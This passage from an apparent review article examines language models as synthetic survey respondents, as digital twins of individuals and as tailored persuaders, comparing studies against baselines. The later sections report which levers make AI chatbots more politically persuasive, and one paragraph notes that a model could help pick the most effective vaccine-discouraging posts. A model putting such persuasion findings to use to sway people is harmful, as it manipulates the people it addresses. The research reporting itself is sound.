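| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

The distribution prompt did better in every case. On the American questions, its scores are typical of predictions 10 to 15 points off on a yes-or-no question, while the single-answer scores are typical of predictions 20 to 25 points off. Chen and colleagues describe the better predictions as essentially the human distribution, which seems generous. They also used simple statistical baselines only for predictions about individuals. For a question asked in earlier surveys, the most recent result would be a natural baseline.

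Smaller models often failed to return usable probabilities. Llama 8B gave invalid output for 57% of the American distribution prompts and 85% of the international ones. Haiku gave invalid output for 40% of the international prompts. These models' scores cover only their valid answers.

Single answers predict groups poorly because the model tends to give the most likely answer for a profile every time. When Chen and colleagues ran the same American prompts twice, Sonnet changed only 1.1% of its answers and Haiku 2.6%. Real people with similar profiles disagree much more, and their most common answer matched only 59% of respondents. If 70% of a group would say yes and the model answers yes for every member, the synthetic sample shows 100% support. The distribution prompt lets the model return 70%.

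### Exaggerated differences between groups

A model that always gives the most likely answer can also make groups look further apart than they are. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support a policy, and the groups are equally large. All of the simulated liberals will support the policy, and none of the simulated conservatives will. The national estimate is still right, at 50%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100. Political views explain 4% of the variation in the real answers and all of it in the simulated ones.

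Chen and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern for nearly every question and demographic trait. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in American attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' responses. For confidence in banks, they explain 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the variation in the models' responses.

The models also exaggerated group differences when asked for a distribution, so forcing them to choose a single answer can't be the whole explanation. On the American questions, the share of variation that a demographic trait explained was typically eight percentage points too high in Sonnet's single answers and ten points too high in its distributions. The models appear to associate opinions with identities more strongly than real people do. Sonnet, the more capable of the two Claude models, exaggerated more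 than Haiku.

This would mislead a company or campaign looking for its most receptive audience. Sonnet's single answers pointed to the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In one case, real people's opinions on whether the government should provide for everyone differed by less than five points between education levels, while the model's answers differed by 74 points.

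Details of the prompt also affect the answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the single answers to the American questions. A researcher can reduce this error by averaging over several orders, but this won't remove a stereotype that appears in every order.

### When personas help

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas improve estimates for a whole population. They used two American and two German surveys and six Llama and Qwen models. For each question, they described every respondent to the model by five of that person's other answers or traits. As a baseline, they asked the model the same question without a persona, once for each person in the survey.

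They chose 20 questions from each survey, half with the least variation in people's answers and half with the most. For questions with unordered options, they measured variation by

−Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share choosing each option and n is the number of options. A 50–50 split on a yes-or-no question scores 1, and a 95–5 split scores 0.29.

Personas gave better population estimates overall and worked best on questions where people disagreed, while prompts without personas worked best where people mostly agreed. This makes sense if a model without a persona tends to repeat the majority's answer. When 95% of people give that answer, repeating it is off by only five points, and a persona may just pull the model away from it. When only half do, the error is 50 points, and the model needs some information about how people differ.

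The choice of traits also affects the accuracy of the estimates. Fröhling and colleagues got the best results by using statistics to select the traits that best predicted the survey answers. When they had language models choose the traits, the estimates were worse and the choices often changed between runs. But the statistical method needs real answers to the same question or a very similar one, so it is harder to use for new questions, where a synthetic sample might be most useful.

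The prompts without personas still asked for one answer at a time, so these results don't show that a population estimate requires simulated individuals. A more demanding baseline would be a single prompt asking what share of Americans would choose each option, which neither Fröhling's team nor Chen's tested.

### Training on past experiments

Another way to improve the distribution of answers is *fine-tuning*, or training a model further on examples of a particular task. Kolluri and colleagues built a dataset for this called SocSci210. It covers 210 American social science experiments and contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants, along with their demographic details. They fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

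They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance answers must move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. On a seven-point scale, moving every answer by one step gives a distance of 0.17.

| Prediction | Distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| All answers equally likely | 0.203 |
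| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five example responses | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Random resampling of the real answers | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen did no better than spreading the answers evenly over the scale. Fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and resampled human answers, which show how much error to expect from chance alone. The distance between the model's answers and the human answers fell by 26%, or by 36% according to the abstract of the conference version. However, the model's guesses about individual participants became slightly less accurate.

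The gains were much larger when the model was trained on other parts of the same experiment. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on three quarters of the experimental conditions and tested it on the rest. The distance fell from 0.219 to as little as 0.063, lower than the 0.090 from resampling the real answers. But most treatments change people's answers only a little, so repeating the answers from the other conditions might also have scored well. The comparison didn't include that baseline.

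A model can also closely match the answers in each condition without predicting the treatment's effect well. A message that moves answers by 0.03 on this scale could matter a great deal to a health department, but that shift is much smaller than the fine-tuned Qwen's typical error of 0.151.

### The right order and the wrong size

A model that makes errors this large in estimating public opinion can still predict which treatments will change it most, because a treatment's effect is the difference between two conditions. If the model overestimates support for a policy by 20 points both with and without a message, subtracting one figure from the other removes the error.

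Too little variation in a model's answers can exaggerate the effects without changing their order. Suppose that people's chances of supporting a policy are spread evenly between 25% and 75%. One message raises everybody's chance by three points and another by five, so real support rises by the same amounts. A model that always gives the most likely answer changes its answer only for personas whose chance crosses 50%. For the weaker message, those are the personas that started between 47% and 50%, which is 3/50 of the sample, or 6%. For the stronger message, it is 10%. The model doubles both effects but still ranks the messages correctly. This is only one possible cause of the exaggeration in the *Nature* study, but it shows that a model can rank messages perfectly without simulating individuals realistically.

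A researcher with 20 possible messages could use a language model to choose five for a real experiment. Using the predicted effects to decide how many people to recruit would be a mistake, because the number needed varies with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting a ten-point rise from around 50% support takes about 400 people per group under the usual standards. If the real effect is five points, detecting it takes about 1,600 per group, and an experiment with 400 per group would probably miss it.

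Rankings can also help people do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that even if a model refuses to write such posts, it might still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

Using a model to replace a survey entirely is riskier than using it to screen messages, especially for minorities and new issues. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Jacy Anthis, a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2025), notes that simulated answers are often less varied than real ones and that models don't generalize well to new settings.

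A safer approach is to combine the predictions with real answers. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study several ways of doing this. The simplest kind of estimate is

average real answer + (average prediction for the population − average prediction for the people surveyed)

If 52% of the people surveyed support a policy, and the model predicts 60% for them and 63% for the whole population, the estimate for the population is 52 + (63 − 60), or 55%. Taking the difference between the two predictions cancels out the model's tendency to overestimate support.

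How many respondents this saves depends on the correlation ρ between individuals' predicted and real answers. With a very large number of predictions and the best weighting, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. A survey of 910 people would then be as precise as an ordinary survey of 1,000 if the correlation were 0.3, and 510 people would be enough if it were 0.7. A model that predicts the average correctly but not how individuals differ would not reduce the number of respondents needed.

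## Language models that imitate particular people

A *digital twin* is a synthetic respondent built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. It is meant to capture how that person differs from everyone else, so matching the population's average isn't enough. Twins based on long interviews or questionnaires do this fairly well for questions that resemble ones the person has already answered. On new topics, they have so far been slightly less accurate than predicting the average answer for everyone.

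### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script from an earlier research project, with questions about life stories, work, health and views on society, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words. They then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

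In the November 2026 version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received data about one participant at a time and predicted that person's answers to 150 survey questions. Park and colleagues always withheld the person's answer to the question being predicted. They also left out 27 survey questions that closely matched questions in the interview. The table gives the share of answers that each method predicted exactly.

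| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned model with demographics | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with the interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
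| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics, including political views, were only one percentage point more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Predictions based on a paragraph that participants had written about themselves were no better than those based on demographics, at 59.7%. The two-hour interview added nine points, and most of that gain remained when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, which lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with bullet points lowered it only to 68.7%, so the content of people's answers mattered much more than their wording.

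Some of the gain came from finding answers in the interview transcripts. In a check on 200 participants, the transcript contained the answer to about 10% of a person's survey questions and implied the answer to another 31%. For example, someone who has received disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. For political attitudes, transcripts contained or implied only 26% of the answers. But even when a transcript gave no clear clue, the interview twins were about five points more accurate than the demographic twins.

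### A ratio of 85%

An earlier version of this study became known for a figure of 85%, which many readers could take to mean that the twins got 85% of the answers right. It is a ratio:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / test-retest agreement

*Test-retest agreement* is how closely people reproduce their own earlier answers when asked again. A twin's score is its accuracy divided by this agreement, which is 79.5% in the table, so a twin that predicted 67.6% of answers correctly would score 85% despite getting nearly a third wrong. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

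A more informative measure is how much a twin closes the gap between the accuracy of that uniform answer and test-retest agreement. The demographic twins closed 5% of the gap, the interview twins half, and the twins with both interviews and surveys two thirds.

Test-retest agreement is a useful reference point, but a model's accuracy can exceed it, because both of a person's answers contain some chance variation. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it 88% of the time. Two answers from the same person will then agree 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right 88% of the time.

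### Choices with money at stake

The personality test measures five traits, such as extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5. The demographic twins missed people's scores by 0.65 points on average, the same error as predicting the average scores for everyone. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47. When people retook the test two weeks later, their own scores differed by 0.30.

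The same information did not help with the economic games, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error across five games was 0.27 for the demographic twins, 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone, and 0.29 for the twins with interviews and surveys. People weren't acting at random, since their own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21.

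Park and colleagues link the failure to *hyper-rationality*, meaning the simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money. The interviews also contained little that could have corrected this. When a language model checked the transcripts, it found a basis for inferring someone's choice in only 5.5% of cases.

Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Such a model can have a lower error than guessing the mean choice for everyone, even if it has learned nothing about individuals, because the median is the single guess with the smallest average error.

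### Nineteen new studies

*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes Twin-2K-500, the largest public source of digital twins. The twins are built from 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and many other topics. In the first test, the twins were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of test-retest accuracy.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. This mega-study, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, covered 164 outcomes, such as people's willingness to share a news article or their views on hiring algorithms. The twins answered the same questions as their human counterparts. The measure of accuracy gave partial credit for near misses:

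accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people, separately for each outcome. It therefore measures whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. (The model with no personal information scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

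Even with the best possible scaling, predictions that have a correlation of 0.20 with people's actual answers reduce the typical error by only 2% compared with giving everyone the average answer. In general, a correlation of r reduces the typical error to √(1 − r²) times the error from giving everyone the average answer.

As with treatment effects, improving the ranking doesn't always reduce errors much. In one of the 19 studies, replacing demographics with the full set of answers raised the correlation for a question about feeling a lack of control from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

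The mega-study identified five ways in which twins distort human behavior:

- *Insufficient individuation* means that twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
- *Stereotyping* means relying too heavily on demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of an individual one.
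- *Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some groups, in this case people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.
- *Ideological bias* shifts answers in a consistent direction. The twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- *Hyper-rationality* appeared here as too much knowledge and too few mistakes. On some questions with objectively correct answers, the twins showed perfect knowledge when people did not.

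Part of the first distortion is unavoidable, because a person's answers include chance variation that no twin could reproduce. To find out how much of the twins' error this variation explains, researchers need people to answer the same questions twice.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Twin-2K-500 includes such repeated answers, and Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used them to separate what is typical of a question from what is typical of a person. They split each answer into three parts:

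answer = item mean + stable deviation + noise

The *item mean* is the average human answer to a question. A person's *stable deviation* is the part of their difference from that average that persists when they answer again, and *noise* is the part that changes.

In an invented example, three people rate from 0 to 10 how much they enjoy camping and how much they trust banks. They do this twice, and each person's two answers to each question happen to average to their usual answer.

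| Person and question | First answer | Second answer | Item mean | Stable deviation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, camping | 9 | 7 | 6 | +2 | +1, then −1 |
| Ben, camping | 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0, then 0 |
| Carla, camping | 6 | 8 | 6 | +1 | −1, then +1 |
| Ana, banks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1, then +1 |
| Ben, banks | 8 | 6 | 4 | +3 | +1, then −1 |
| Carla, banks | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0, then 0 |

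The stable deviation has two parts. One is a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others, which Ahn and colleagues call the person signal. Ana's stable deviations average +1, Ben's 0 and Carla's −1. The other part, the person-by-question signal, is what remains on each question. For Ben, it is −3 on camping and +3 on banks. A model based only on his general tendency would predict the average answer to both questions and miss both deviations.

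Real answers don't separate this neatly. Ahn and colleagues therefore estimated the size of each part statistically, from about 2,000 people's answers to 49 questions, given roughly four weeks apart. Of the variance in people's deviations from the item means:

- 38.8% was noise
- 6.4% was the person signal
- 54.8% was the person-by-question signal

More than half of the variation between people's answers is therefore stable but specific to the question. The twins recovered about a third of the differences between people that hold across questions, but only about a tenth of the much larger stable differences that are specific to each question, so most of their error on individual differences was not noise.

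The twins did much better on some topics than others. On ten questions about people's support for policies, they recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-question signal. On 29 questions outside that task, they recovered about 1%, although people's answers to those questions were nearly as stable as their answers about policies. A persona that includes political views helps predict someone's support for a policy, but perhaps contains very little information about how that person will respond in an experiment on judgment.

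### The average answer as a baseline

In the camping example, predicting the item mean for everyone misses the first answers by an average of 2.3 points out of 10, an accuracy of 77%. That is higher than the twins' accuracy in the mega-study, and it requires no information about Ana, Ben or Carla.

Ahn and colleagues applied this baseline to four real datasets. They excluded each person's own answer from the item mean used to predict it. The definition of accuracy varies slightly across the four rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

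| Dataset | Language model | Item mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| American election survey | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| SocSci210 experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% |

The item mean was more accurate than the twins every time. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 93% of test-retest accuracy, compared with 89% for the twins. A ratio of 88% or 89% is therefore not evidence that a twin has captured anything about an individual.

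The twins did contain some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues paired each participant in the mega-study with predictions meant for someone else, the predictions explained less than 0.04% of the variance in people's deviations, down from 4.4%. But this information was too weak to make up for errors about the average person. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale.

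The baseline has an advantage because it uses human answers to the question being predicted. A company with a new question would have to collect answers to calculate the item mean, but it wouldn't need many. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' averages in the mega-study were about as accurate as the average of ten real people. A survey of 50 people would therefore usually estimate the average better than the twins, and the company could then predict that average for everyone.

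### Learning from other people's answers

If some people have answered the new question, an ordinary statistical model can also learn how the answers vary with personal characteristics. This *supervised* model is a harder baseline to beat than the item mean because it makes a different prediction for each person. It also helps show whether a twin fails because the persona lacks information or because the language model doesn't use it.

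In the mega-study, Peng and colleagues trained decision trees to predict some participants' answers to each question from the records used to build the twins, then tested the trees on the remaining participants. The trees needed about 180 training participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. The records evidently contain only limited information about the new outcomes, or at least limited information that decision trees can learn from 650 people.

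Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear method that keeps a model from relying too heavily on chance patterns. It explained 9.0% of the variance in people's deviations in the mega-study, compared with 4.4% for the twins. On Twin-2K-500, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%, so the language model left some information unused. But 61.2% of the variance in deviations on Twin-2K-500 was stable, so the regression also failed to explain most of that stable variance.

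In the interview study, decision trees given people's demographics and other survey answers reached 72.6%, practically the same as the best twins without fine-tuning. Unlike the twins, the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. A twin's clearest practical advantage is that it can sometimes match a trained model before anyone has answered the question.

Fine-tuning gives up that advantage in return for accuracy. In the interview study, training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. In the mega-study, a model fine-tuned on people's answers to different questions became worse at telling individuals apart, even though the spread of its answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. Ahn and colleagues found that the person-by-question signal it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance in deviations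 to 1.7%.

When a question is repeated, a person's own earlier answer predicts the new one far better than any of these. In Twin-2K-500, earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-question signal, while the twins recovered 10%. Earlier answers can't recover all of the signal because they also contain noise. With a signal of 54.8% and question-specific noise of 37.5%, they should recover about 54.8/(54.8 + 37.5), or 59%. Someone who wants to know whether a customer still likes a product should therefore check that customer's last answer before building a twin.

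### Tests in Germany and across Europe

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built language-model twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. They set aside 183 questions at random and gave the models up to 766 of each person's answers to the other questions. The questions covered subjects including work, income, housing, family and migration.

The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation in the mega-study. Personal information raised one model's accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points over an empty persona, compared with 1.4 points in the mega-study. The models were small, open-weight ones that run on a single graphics processor, so a more powerful language model can't explain the higher scores.

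More information helped, but with diminishing returns. For the twins as a whole, most of the improvement came from the first three quarters of the persona questions. Choosing the questions on which Germans differed most worked no better than choosing questions at random.

Splitting the questions at random makes the task easier than predicting answers in a new study, because questions on the same subject end up on both sides of the split. Someone's answers about their job and home limit what they can plausibly say about their income or rent. Ahn and colleagues also point out that the German study did not compare its twins with the average human answer. An empty persona is an easier baseline to beat if the language model misjudges what the average German would say.

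In *Answering the persona, not the person* (November 2026), Suchecki and Florès used less information and got much weaker results. They described 14,000 people from 28 European countries to two language models, using attributes such as country and personal values. They compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with each person's actual answers and with a statistical model's predictions for a typical person with the same attributes.

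| Answers | Correlation with the typical answer | Correlation with the actual person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| The actual people | 0.44 | |

The language models' answers followed the typical answer more closely than real people's did. The attributes explained 19% of the variance in real answers (a correlation of 0.44). The better language model's answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual person's, which amounts to about 8% of the variance, less than half of what the statistical model could explain from the same attributes.

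Asking the models again didn't restore the missing variety. Their repeated answers to the same prompt varied only 12% as much as the answers of real people with the same attributes. Increasing this randomness would help only to reproduce the spread of answers in a group, because it usually makes a prediction for one person worse.

### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

The interview study and the mega-study report very different correlations partly because they measure different things. Park and colleagues calculated a correlation across questions or traits for each participant, then averaged over participants. A model can do well on this measure by predicting high answers to the questions that most people give high answers to. On the personality test, the demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73, even though their average error was no smaller than that from predicting the average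 scores for everyone. The mega-study's 0.20 isn't comparable because it measures how well predictions match the differences between people on one question at a time.

But the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement. In the interview study, the twins with interviews and surveys correctly predicted 13.5 percentage points more answers than the most common answer did, a gain that a prediction that is the same for everyone can't produce. These twins also agreed with the actual person more often (73% of questions) than with a model that had no personal information (64%). The demographic twins agreed with the person on only 61% of questions and with the model on 75%. Richer information therefore reversed the first of the mega-study's distortions in this sample, though the twins' answers still varied less than people's.

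The questions are a better explanation for the difference in results. Many survey questions in the interview study closely resemble others in the same survey. A model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, could use that person's view of sex between teenagers. The mega-study instead used new studies on subjects that the twins' records often didn't cover. Decision trees, which aren't language models, also performed well in the interview study and poorly in the mega-study, so much of the difference must lie in the data. The economic games fit this explanation too, because the interviews and surveys contained little about how people would play them.

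The baselines also differed. In August 2026, Ahn and colleagues reported that none of the six comparable studies they found, including the earlier version of the interview study, compared its twins with the average answer. The interview study's November version includes the most common answer as a baseline, and the twins beat it by ten points. The item mean's advantage in four datasets is therefore specific to those datasets and the models that produced the predictions, rather than a general rule about digital twins.

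It is unclear how much newer language models would change the mega-study's results. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. But neither they nor Ahn and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the interview study's latest results. Those results come from a single sample of Americans, and outsiders can't rebuild the interview twins because the transcripts are private. Between collecting the data and making the latest revisions, Park and two coauthors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior.

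Researchers also disagree about whether the records lack the relevant facts or the models fail to use them. Better language models could close the gap if the facts are there, but they won't help much if the facts are missing, and researchers would have to ask people different questions. The ridge regression suggests that Twin-2K-500 has both problems, since it captured only a quarter of the stable differences between people, though that was nearly three times as much as the twins captured. Giving the mega-study's questions to the people who sat for the two-hour interviews would show whether a life story contains the missing facts.

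## Messages tailored to one person

A digital twin has to predict many of a person's answers, but a persuader only needs to predict which message will work best on that person. Language models have made it easy to write a separate message for everyone, a practice known as *personalization* or *microtargeting*. To find out what knowing the person adds, researchers need to compare the tailored message with the best single message for everyone, because a comparison with no message would also include the effect of arguments that work on anybody. In experiments with language models, tailoring has mostly added little, and making the arguments stronger for everyone has added more.

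### When tailoring pays

Suppose a health department has two messages about a vaccine, one about protecting relatives and one about the clinic's convenience. Half the people in each of two towns are parents. The table shows how many percentage points each message adds to the share of people willing to get the vaccine.

| Town | Message | Parents | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Relatives | 8 | 4 | 6 |
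| First | Convenience | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second | Relatives | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | Convenience | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

In the first town, parents respond twice as strongly as others to the message about relatives, but it is the better message for both groups, so tailoring can't improve on sending it to everyone. In the second town, the better message differs between the groups. Sending each group its own adds (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points, one more than sending everyone the message about relatives.

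The size of this benefit depends on what tailored messages are compared with. In the second town, they beat no message by 6 points, deliberately mismatched messages by 3.5, randomly chosen messages by 1.75, and the best single message by 1.

Tailoring also depends on identifying people correctly. If the department guesses who is a parent and is right with probability a, its messages add 6a + 2.5(1 − a) points on average. That exceeds 5 only if a is above 71%. Digital twins capture little of what distinguishes one person from another, so a persuader who relied on them could easily do worse than one who ignored individual differences.

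Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, define the *personalization effect* as

ψ = average outcome under the best rule for assigning messages − average outcome under the best single message

In theory ψ can't be negative, because the rule could assign everyone the same message. But a rule learned from limited data can do worse than a single message, because finding the best message for each subgroup takes more data than finding the best one overall.

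To test whether personalization helps, Li and Brunskill choose the personalized rule and the best single option on one part of the data and compare them on another, over many random splits. They applied this test to a trial of short exercises, such as making a study plan, meant to help 199,517 online students finish a course. Assigning the exercises by six facts about each student raised completion by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Personalizing joke recommendations did help, raising the average rating by 0.134 points out of 5. The joke recommender used each user's ratings of 90 other jokes, which probably predict their rating of the next joke much better than six background facts predict whether a student will finish a course.

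In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues compared tailored political ads with the single best ad, according to MIT News' *Study*. They first tested many video ads on more than 23,000 people. In a second round, more than 5,000 people were each shown either the ad that had worked best overall, a random ad, an ad chosen to suit them, or no ad. For campaigns on a single issue, choosing ads by one characteristic, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using up to four characteristics added no benefit, so a group model was enough. The benefit of tailoring varied considerably between the two policies tested.

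### Single messages and debates

An early test found no benefit from tailoring messages with a language model. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people in the United States either no message or a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written on one of four political issues. For some messages, they gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, occupation and party. Generic messages raised support by an average of 6.20 percentage points, tailored messages by 4.83, and messages tailored to the wrong facts by 3.12. Messages tailored to nine facts were no more persuasive than messages tailored to one.

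Tailored and generic messages did not differ significantly overall (P = 0.226), though tailored messages did significantly worse on two of the four issues. The 95% range implied by that P-value is roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of tailoring, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may oversimplify what each group believes, which would fit the exaggerated group differences in synthetic samples. The generic messages were also easier to beat than Tappin's best ad, because they came from a standard prompt and nobody had tested which one worked best.

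A debate experiment the next year seemed to show a large benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the topic's proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterward, relative to debates with a human who had no personal data.

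| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. The estimated effect of the data alone is about 49% higher odds (1.812/1.219). The original paper reported this difference as significant because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changes the P-value from 0.04 to 0.07, and the 95% range runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. If a debate with personal data and one without it differ in persuasiveness, the one with data is therefore more persuasive about 60% of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal data was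 more persuasive than ordinary people, but it doesn't establish whether the data helped.

### Personalization beside other ways to persuade

A much larger study, published in *Science*, measured the benefit more precisely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They tested three ways of personalizing:

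- adding the person's initial opinion, and their own explanation of it, to the prompt
- fine-tuning models on conversations that included this information along with nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI
- giving the same information to a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will change the person's mind most

On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The table compares this effect with those of other changes.

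| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The reward model and the newer GPT-4o are examples of *post-training*, which adjusts a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The figure for computing power is an average over all the models, but among commercial models alone, which differ in their post-training, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

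Telling the model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion five times as much as personalization did, without using any information about the person. Telling it to appeal to the audience's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims, although the most persuasive models' claims were less accurate when they were told to rely on facts.

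Personalization may also have added little because the baseline model, which had no personal data, could still answer each person's objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing some facts before the conversation starts, and people may reveal the most useful ones anyway. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring static messages either, though advance information might be expected to matter more there because a static message can't adapt to replies. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

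Personal data may have had more influence in the debates because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little room for facts, choosing an argument that suits the person might matter more. But chance could also explain the difference, since GPT-4 received personal data in only 150 debates.

### Personality and mismatched messages

Studies that use personality have reported more success. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, with 1,788 participants, that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unpersonalized ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a small benefit from matching political ads to personality. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) argues that tailoring needs such psychological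 information because demographic facts aren't enough.

But some of these experiments compare tailored messages with unmatched ones, which is an easier test than comparing them with the best single message. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared ads that matched a person's personality with ads that didn't. People high in openness to experience rated their intention to buy at 4.14 after a matched ad and 3.69 after an unmatched one. For neuroticism, matched ads scored lower, at 3.77 against 4.15, though that difference could be due to chance. Even the result for openness doesn't show that matched ads would beat showing everyone the single ad that works best overall. In the second town, the benefit of tailoring was 3.5 times as large when tailored messages were compared with mismatched ones as when they were compared with the best single message.

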